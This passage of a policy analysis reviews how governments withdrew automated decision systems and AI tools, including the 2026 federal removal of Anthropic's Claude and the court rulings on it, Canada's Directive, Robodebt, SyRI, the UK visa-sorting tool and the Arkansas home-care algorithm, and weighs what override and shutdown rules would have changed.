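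Meanwhile, the department was planning to give face recognition to more officers. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that ICE intended to offer potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that verifies a person's immigration status. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, described a departmental document about issuing local police the technology that federal agents use. The app may be Mobile Fortify or a related app. Both reports came out in June, before the department published its revised safeguards. Wider access would make the technology harder to withdraw later, since ICE would have to cut off police forces across the country as well as its own agents.

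### Why "retired" doesn't mean "non-compliant"

About 9% of the AI uses in the government-wide 2025 inventory were retired, according to FedScoop. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the total as 3,611, so roughly 325 uses had ended. The inventory doesn't show that the rules ended these uses.

OMB required agencies to report each use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired, and none of these statuses shows why a use ended. Most of the retirements probably happened well before the April 2026 deadline, because agencies had to submit their lists by 22 December 2025, although some revised them later. An agency could have retired a use early because of the coming deadline, but it would have reported the same status for an ordinary cancellation.

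Outsiders can infer little from a retired tool's inventory status, because it is the same whatever the reason for retirement. Veterans Affairs, which reported 367 uses, might retire a tool that marks possible polyps during colonoscopies because the supplier released a better product, the trial ended on the planned date, doctors ignored the marks, or the hospital ran out of money for the licence. The department might also find that nobody had independently reviewed the tool, and stop using it as M-25-21 requires.

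The safeguard answers don't do much to explain withdrawals either, because OMB requires them only for deployed high-impact uses. Once an agency retires a tool, it no longer has to report whether the tool had a fail-safe or an appeal process, so evidence that could have explained the withdrawal may be lost. OMB could fix most of this by adding a multiple-choice question asking whether the use ended because of missing safeguards, poor results, cost, replacement or the planned end of a trial. Some agencies would choose the least embarrassing answer, but an inspector general could at least check it.

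### The order to remove Anthropic's products

Early in 2026, federal agencies showed that they could stop using some AI very quickly. They did so because of Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow all lawful uses.

In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and was barring military contractors from doing business with it. Both posts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Neither mentions M-25-21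 or a missing safeguard, and the president's order applied to every use of Claude, whether high-impact or not.

Agencies began to comply the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service that offers AI to other agencies, and ended the deal that had made Claude cheaply available across government, as Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported. Veterans Affairs suspended access four days later, and Homeland Security's leaders asked for firewall blocks. The court's order and FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* show what happened at some of the others:

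| Agency | How quickly it stopped | What replaced Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access the same day | No replacement reported; the agency had barely started using Claude |
| Treasury | Within about a week | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, with xAI's Grok in testing |
| State | Began at once; some staff had until 6 March to move | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the department's chatbot |
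| Health and Human Services | Disabled its main access within days | None named; divisions had to look for alternatives |
| NASA | Ended some access at once and planned to finish within six months | Unclear for two chatbots |
| Pentagon | Set a limit of 180 days | Not stated |

The switch was easiest at Treasury, where about 100 engineers had used Claude to write code. A spokesman said the move to other products "has proceeded easily". The State Department could also switch quickly because it had built its chatbot, StateChat, to run on more than one model. But Nextgov/FCW (2026) reported that the replacement model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than the Claude version's. Staff could still use it to summarize and translate, but it had less information about recent events.

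Health and Human Services disabled Claude before telling its divisions to work out which systems depended on it and what could replace them, and while it was still waiting for detailed federal guidance. Disabling an office assistant this way did little visible harm, but if a benefits office had relied on the disabled system, people might have missed payments before anyone found the dependency.

Nobody had a complete list of where Claude was in use, and agencies' inventories were a poor guide to what they had to switch off. Roughly half of the 20 inventories FedScoop reviewed mentioned Claude or Anthropic. Treasury, with its 100 engineers, didn't mention Claude. Agencies can also buy Claude through cloud companies or inside another supplier's product, and may list only the seller.

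The removal shows that agencies can act within days when the president gives a direct order and other products can do the same work. This makes it harder to blame slow compliance with M-25-21 on technical obstacles alone, since agencies had a year to prepare for that deadline. But most of the known civilian uses were drafting, summarizing and coding, and an engineer who loses one coding assistant can switch to another the same day. A tool that has scored benefit claims for six years would be harder to replace. Staff would have to decide claims by hand or test a new scoring model while claimants waited for their money.

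The Pentagon's longer schedule is probably a better guide to how long it takes to remove deeply embedded systems. In early March, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by early September. The Pentagon was apparently still removing them on 25 September, although court orders may have interrupted the work. Contractors had to change their systems too. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

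### The court rulings on Anthropic

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order and the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) restored the situation that existed before 27 February, but it didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching suppliers. On 3 April, GSA (2026) announced that it was restoring Anthropic's products. By 6 April, federal workers were learning that they could log back in, according to *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026).

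On 27 August the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied it the notice the Constitution requires. She permanently barred enforcement of the measures, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports. The ruling also covered eight other agencies' final orders to stop using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk.

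The ruling doesn't make ordinary withdrawals unlawful. The judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, but objected to the breadth of its measures and the reasons for them. An agency that stops using a tool because the tool has no impact assessment should be in a much safer legal position, especially if it recorded that reason at the time. A "retired" status in the 2025 inventories doesn't explain why the agency stopped using the tool.

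The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a broader procurement law from 2018. In a separate case, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one.

 

That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that the defense secretary could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*).

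The two courts also looked at whether the supplier could switch off the government's AI. In the California case, no one disputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Washington majority answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. An agency can keep running a version it has already tested if its contract allows, but it depends on the supplier for new versions.

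After the September ruling, civilian agencies could use Claude and the Pentagon could exclude it. Anthropic said it was considering further review, so either position could still change.

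## Withdrawals outside the US federal government and what prompted them

No Canadian department appears to have said publicly that it paused or ended a system for breaking the Directive. Governments elsewhere have dropped dozens of automated decision systems, usually after lawsuits, press reports or disappointing results. Rules on override and shutdown seldom played a part, partly because few governments had such rules when the best-documented systems failed.

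### The Canadian record

Departments publish impact assessments before launch, so these are a poor place to look for withdrawals. Canada's federal AI register is better, since the government says it covers systems that "are or have been in use", and an entry can list a system as retired, according to Scassa. Das and colleagues count about 70 of the 409 entries as neither in development nor in production. But the fields Scassa describes don't include the reason for a retirement, so the entry for a system stopped for breaking the Directive would look the same as the entry for one whose licence had expired.

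In September 2023 a member of Parliament asked departments whether anyone had found them in breach of the Directive, and what the consequences were. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada replied in *CIMM* (2023) that nobody had. The department had published seven impact assessments, more than any other department, and all seven systems were at Level II. It also reported a perfect score on the Directive in the government's latest review of how well departments are managed.

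The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2023) reported in October that the immigration department hadn't monitored its automated eligibility tool for permanent residence applications and didn't know whether the tool shortened waits overall or treated some groups worse than others. According to a passage of the audit quoted by the Canadian Bar Association, the tool sent applicants from certain countries to manual processing at higher rates. The Auditor General's office told a Canadian House of Commons committee that applicants the tool passed got faster decisions, while the others continued to wait a long time.

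The Directive requires departments to monitor outcomes, so the audit's findings are hard to reconcile with a perfect score. The score may have depended on paperwork, such as whether the department had published its assessments. The auditors wanted the department to look for harmful differences and reduce them, and there is no sign that it stopped using the tool.

A more recent failure also seems to have ended without a withdrawal. In early 2026 the department refused an application from a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The refusal described her job as "wiring and assembling control circuits", according to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which quotes the *Toronto Star*. The department disclosed that generative AI had supported the processing, but said that an officer had verified the generated content and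 that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. Its AI strategy, published in February 2026, also says that officers make all refusals after their own review (Jamaica Gleaner (2026)). If AI did invent the job duties, the officer could have corrected them but did not.

Canadian authorities used privacy law to stop one well-known system. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, told privacy commissioners in 2020 that it would leave Canada in response to their joint investigation. The national police force was its last Canadian client.

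The lack of a known withdrawal under Canada's Directive is weak evidence that the country's systems work well. The 2023 text did not expressly require departments to stop using a faulty system, so they could comply by repairing it. They could also switch it off without a public announcement.

### Two studies of cancelled systems

The largest collection of cancelled government systems comes from Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, a study by the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University. In 2020 they asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They found 61 systems that governments had paused or cancelled, and then studied 12 in detail, with 23 interviews. They coded every factor that seemed to influence each decision, so one system can count several times:

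| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a public body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |
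| Other | 5 |

Some of these categories are broader than their names suggest. Nine of the 19 cases of legal action were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, which are closer to legislation than to lawsuits. The study found ten legal challenges in the usual sense, of which eight succeeded, one was still pending, and one ended when the government gave up the system before a court could rule.

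Governments had already put 31 of the 61 systems into use. Of those 31, 18 were cancelled after a legal challenge or a government review, and 17 of the cancellations involved investigative or critical press coverage. Another 18 entries were bans or moratoriums, most of which came before any known use. Nine systems ended after a pilot, and three ended during development.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines how 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms unfolded, including some against private companies. The researchers found the campaigns through incident databases, earlier research and conversations with experts. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms. Typically, critics learned that a system existed or did harm, then gathered evidence and publicized it. The owner then had to respond and decide whether to repair the system, drop it or leave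 it alone.

Most of the 24 owners dropped their algorithms by choice. Decisions forced by a court or regulator took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's home-care budgets, and their lawyers spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before securing a settlement. Johnson and colleagues also found that most owners didn't revisit the decisions an algorithm had already influenced. Employers didn't reconsider rejected résumés, for example, and a child-welfare agency didn't reopen the cases it had closed.

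Both studies could include only cancellations that left a public trace, which probably makes publicity look more important than it was. Suppose governments end 100 systems in a year, 20 after critical press reports and 80 quietly because they cost too much. Researchers who search the news might find all 20 of the criticized systems but only 5 of the others. Press criticism would then appear in 80% of their cases, when the true share was 20%. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. Johnson and colleagues picked cases with enough public material to build a timeline. They also defined abandonment as a response to actual or potential harm, which excludes tools dropped only because they became too expensive.

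The researchers selected cases for variety, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns either. Neither study includes a sample of systems that nobody campaigned against, so they can't show how much a newspaper story raises the chance of withdrawal.

### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. Its software compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had declared. If the figures differed and the recipient didn't resolve the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period worked, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the result.

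The law, however, based benefits on actual income in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she correctly claimed benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$500 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so the software could calculate that she had claimed too much.

LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that government lawyers advised in November 2014, before the robodebt scheme began, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The proposal that went to cabinet the following year didn't mention averaging and stated that no change in the law was needed, according to an overview by the royal commission (a public inquiry with legal powers), reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

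Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, contacting recipients and, if necessary, employers. The new scheme started with 866,857 possible overpayments, and its planned savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of recipients made contact.

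Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. It was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal in effect overrode the software in individual cases by setting aside debts that rested only on income averaging. Appealing against those decisions would have risked a binding ruling. The department didn't appeal, and it went on averaging everyone else's income.

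The decisive pressure came in 2019, when two women who had received debt notices took test cases to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. In November, five years after the first legal warning, the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts. It continued to match data but required further evidence of income.

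The government addressed past decisions unusually thoroughly, though mostly because of another lawsuit. When it settled that class action in November 2020, it agreed to repay A$751 million and pay A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle an appeal.

### The Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI

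The Dutch social affairs ministry's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records on tax, benefits, housing, debts and other matters to identify people who might be committing fraud. Local authorities and national agencies could ask the ministry to run it on an area, and they usually chose poor neighbourhoods. The software then listed people or addresses to investigate. The people listed weren't told, and the ministry kept the risk model secret.

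The first warnings came in 2014, while the government was preparing the detailed rules. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, thought the list of permitted data was so broad that it was hard to imagine personal data it excluded. The government went ahead, and in 2018 civil-society groups sued, joined by two well-known writers and a trade union federation.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque for anyone to check whether it was accurate or discriminatory, and too intrusive for the safeguards it had. The government didn't appeal. The ruling came about two years after the lawsuit began and almost six years after the Council of State's warning.

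SyRI had no official replacement at first, but in 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that officials had kept using a pared-down version in some neighbourhoods. The court had ruled on the legislation, so its judgment didn't reopen past investigations. Johnson and colleagues mention payments of €30,000 to Dutch families wrongly accused of benefit fraud. Those payments were for a separate scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority used a different risk model.

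### The British visa-sorting tool

From 2015 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, used what it called a streaming tool to sort visa applications into green, amber and red, partly by nationality. Officers gave red applications more scrutiny and refused them more often. A nationality with many refusals could then look riskier the next time officials updated the tool.

Officers made every final decision and could grant a visa to someone rated red. But in 2017 the independent inspector of borders and immigration warned that the ratings might influence officers who were supposed to judge each application on its merits. The Home Office kept the tool. The *Financial Times* reported on it in 2019, and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a migrants' rights charity, brought a legal challenge with the campaign group Foxglove.

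In August 2020, about three years after the inspector's warning and before a court had heard the full case, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool within days. It didn't accept the claim of discrimination. While it redesigned the process, it used an interim method that left out nationality and relied on details of the applicant, such as previous travel. It made no general offer to reconsider applications it had refused while the tool was in use. The case ended without a judgment on whether the tool had been lawful.

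### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for helpers who wash, dress and feed disabled people in their own homes. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used her judgment to set their weekly hours. The state then began using an algorithm to set the hours. It sorted people into groups based on their answers to a questionnaire, and everyone in a group got the same number of hours. Many people with severe disabilities lost a large share of their care even though their condition hadn't improved.

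The first warnings came from the people whose hours had fallen. Johnson and colleagues recount that one of them wrote to the state asking it to turn off the algorithm and return to human assessment, but nobody in the state could explain the reduction. Nurses couldn't add hours when the result was plainly too low. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and during the litigation its lawyers found that the software had handled conditions such as cerebral palsy and diabetes incorrectly.

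In May 2018 a state judge struck down the algorithm because the state hadn't given the public proper notice before adopting it. The state then tried to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule, which suggests that it had no other method ready, and the judge blocked that too. A new assessment replaced the algorithm at the start of 2019, three years after the cuts began, and nurses again estimated how long each task would take. The state later paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position.

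### Withdrawals in Amsterdam and Sweden

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications the city should investigate for errors or fraud, and ended the project in November 2023. The system became widely known in June 2025, when *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of it.

The developers left nationality and gender out of the model but still tested it for bias. An early version was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch, so the team adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data until the gap nearly disappeared. The city then tried the model on real applications for about three months in 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

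The alderman responsible cancelled the project. Stopping was easy because caseworkers had never given up their usual way of screening applications, and the city kept using it. That method may have its own biases, which are harder to measure because each caseworker applies it a little differently. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from an early stage, but the test results seem to have been the deciding factor.

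Of these withdrawals, that of a risk model in Sweden in 2025 came closest to being prompted by a rule about AI. The country's social insurance agency had used the model since about 2013 to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming benefits for staying home with a sick child. A government inspectorate criticized the model's effect on equal treatment in 2018, and in November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that it wrongly flagged women and people with foreign backgrounds more often than others. The data-protection authority opened an investigation in 2025.

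The agency stopped using the model during the investigation, and the regulator then closed the case. A spokesperson told *Computer Weekly* that the agency had wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and had no plans to bring it back because it now got better data from employers. The Act's duties for high-risk systems didn't yet apply when the agency withdrew the model. The agency was also facing questions from a regulator and two newsrooms, and it had a substitute for the model, so it is hard to estimate how much the Act influenced the decision.

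### How the triggers compare

| System | First known warning | Stopped | Gap | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, November 2014 | November 2019 | 5 years | Lawsuits and new legal advice |
| SyRI | Advisory body, 2014 | February 2020 | Almost 6 years | Court ruling |
| British visa tool | Inspector, 2017 | August 2020 | About 3 years | Lawsuit, before a ruling |
| Arkansas algorithm | People who lost care, 2016 | Ruling in 2018, replaced in 2019 | 2 to 3 years | Court ruling |
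| Smart Check | City's own tests, 2022–23 | November 2023 | About a year | Poor results in a pilot |
| Swedish risk model | Inspectorate, 2018 | 2025 | About 7 years | Regulator, press and a coming law |

Courts can force an unwilling agency to stop using a system, and most of the money people got back came from lawsuits. But judges often rule on narrow grounds. The Arkansas court objected to how the state had adopted its algorithm, so the state could in principle have used the same algorithm again after giving proper notice. Successful challenges relied mostly on general laws on privacy, social security or rule-making, which legislators had written without algorithms in mind.

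Press reports can prompt withdrawals much faster. Oregon's human services department had used a child-welfare screening tool for about four years when it decided to drop it, two weeks after an Associated Press story about such tools. A US senator from Oregon had asked the department about racial bias as soon as the story appeared, which may have sped up the decision. Press attention also depends on luck. The visa tool sorted applications for about four years before the *Financial Times* wrote about it.

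Legislators are best placed to stop a whole class of systems. Michigan used software that wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and in 2017 the state legislature required staff to make such findings by hand. City councils banned police use of facial recognition, in some cases before any officer had tried it. A ban also prevents good uses, and councils can only ban tools they know about.

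Oversight bodies have a mixed record of stopping automated systems. A critical review by the Los Angeles police department's inspector general helped to end LASER in 2019, a program for identifying likely offenders and dangerous areas. The British inspector's warning didn't stop the visa tool, and the Australian royal commission found that the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal had failed to hinder Robodebt. The outcomes probably depended less on the quality of the reviews than on whether anyone could use them. In Los Angeles, a community coalition had pressed for the review and was ready to act on it.

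Poor performance is the most common factor in Redden and colleagues' list, but "effectiveness" may be partly a polite explanation. An agency accused of discrimination can reduce embarrassment and legal risk by saying that a tool didn't work. The explanation is more convincing in some cases. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, tried predictive policing software for four years, invited outside researchers to evaluate it, and decided not to continue.

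Money can lead a government to drop an automated system or make it harder to drop. In 2020 the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program for predicting where crimes would occur, and the chief cited the budget rather than the years of protest against the program. In Indiana, a contract made it harder for the state to leave an automated welfare system that had wrongly denied thousands of people food stamps and medical cover. The supplier expected the state to honour the contract, and the two sides fought a long and expensive court battle.

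The ten factors in the 2022 study don't include internal rules on automated decisions. Its research ended in September 2020, only months after Canadian departments had to start complying with the Directive and years before the US memos, so the researchers had little to find.

### What an override or shutdown rule would have changed

Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and Arkansas had no general rule like the Directive or M-25-21 when they launched these systems. All four launched them before the Directive took effect in April 2019.

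An override rule would have helped most in Arkansas. A nurse who visited someone with cerebral palsy could see that the hours of care were too few, and under the earlier system she could have raised them. The rule would have restored that power, so she could have protected her own patients from the coding errors while the lawsuit went on. The rule would have helped less in Britain and the Netherlands, where officials could already disregard a rating or a flag. Critics there objected to sorting people by nationality and to combining so much personal data in secret, and deciding individual cases correctly would not have stopped either practice.

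The British case might have ended sooner if the Home Office had been obliged to suspend a tool once it had reason to think the tool threatened fundamental rights, as Article 26 of the AI Act will require. The inspector's report would then have been hard to ignore. But the Home Office would have judged for itself whether the report was reason enough, and it maintained to the end that the tool was lawful.

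It is less clear whether Canada's Directive would have prevented Robodebt. The Directive requires departments to consult their lawyers, but the Australian officials had legal advice and left its substance out of the cabinet proposal. A published impact assessment might have made the problem harder to hide, since an outside lawyer could have noticed the income averaging and asked about its legal basis. However, the officials who concealed the problem from cabinet would also have filled in the assessment questionnaire.

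Some current rules wouldn't have covered Robodebt. The software divided annual income by 26, which is fixed arithmetic, so it isn't AI under M-25-21 or the EU's AI Act. Those rules probably wouldn't cover the Arkansas algorithm either, since it applied set criteria to questionnaire answers. Canada's broader definition covers both. Several of the most harmful systems on record were this simple, which is a strong argument for defining scope as Canada does.

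Agencies also tend to resist longer when they have no fallback. Australia could stop averaging at once without delaying anyone's benefit, and lost only the expected savings. Arkansas had to set somebody's hours every week, and it fought to keep an algorithm that a judge had struck down. Johnson and colleagues describe a much quicker reversal in Britain, where pupils protested in August 2020 against exam grades that an algorithm had adjusted. The authorities dropped those grades within four days of the A-level results. Schools had already submitted teachers' grades for every pupil, so the authorities had replacements ready and could change past decisions as quickly as future ones.

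### Systems that were never launched

Defenders of these rules can reply that a good rule leads to few withdrawals because it stops bad systems early. A manager who has to answer 106 questions, face an outside reviewer and publish the result may drop a bad idea at the design stage, and that idea would never appear in a public record of withdrawals.

About half the entries in the 2022 study were bans, pilots or projects in development, so governments do stop systems early. In New Zealand, a minister decided against using a model to predict child abuse after hearing criticism of the plan. Los Angeles County gave up a risk-scoring system for child welfare after a pilot because it couldn't see how the variables affected a family's score. Neither decision resulted from an override or shutdown rule, but a rule that makes managers ask the same questions earlier could plausibly lead to more withdrawals.

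This reply fits almost any record. Canada has announced no withdrawals, so supporters can credit the Directive with keeping bad systems out, but they could also have credited it with catching them if Canada had withdrawn twenty. Projects abandoned before launch would provide better evidence, but they leave no public assessment because Canadian departments publish only the second of their two impact questionnaires.

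The Treasury Board Secretariat could also ask for the first questionnaire and a sentence on why any abandoned project ended. If 100 projects started and 70 launched, some of the other 30 would have run out of money or lost their sponsor. But if 10 ended because a peer reviewer found a serious fault, or because nobody could design a workable human check, that would be good evidence of prevention. The planned second version of the AI register could provide some of this information if it keeps the entries for systems now in development and records what happened to them.
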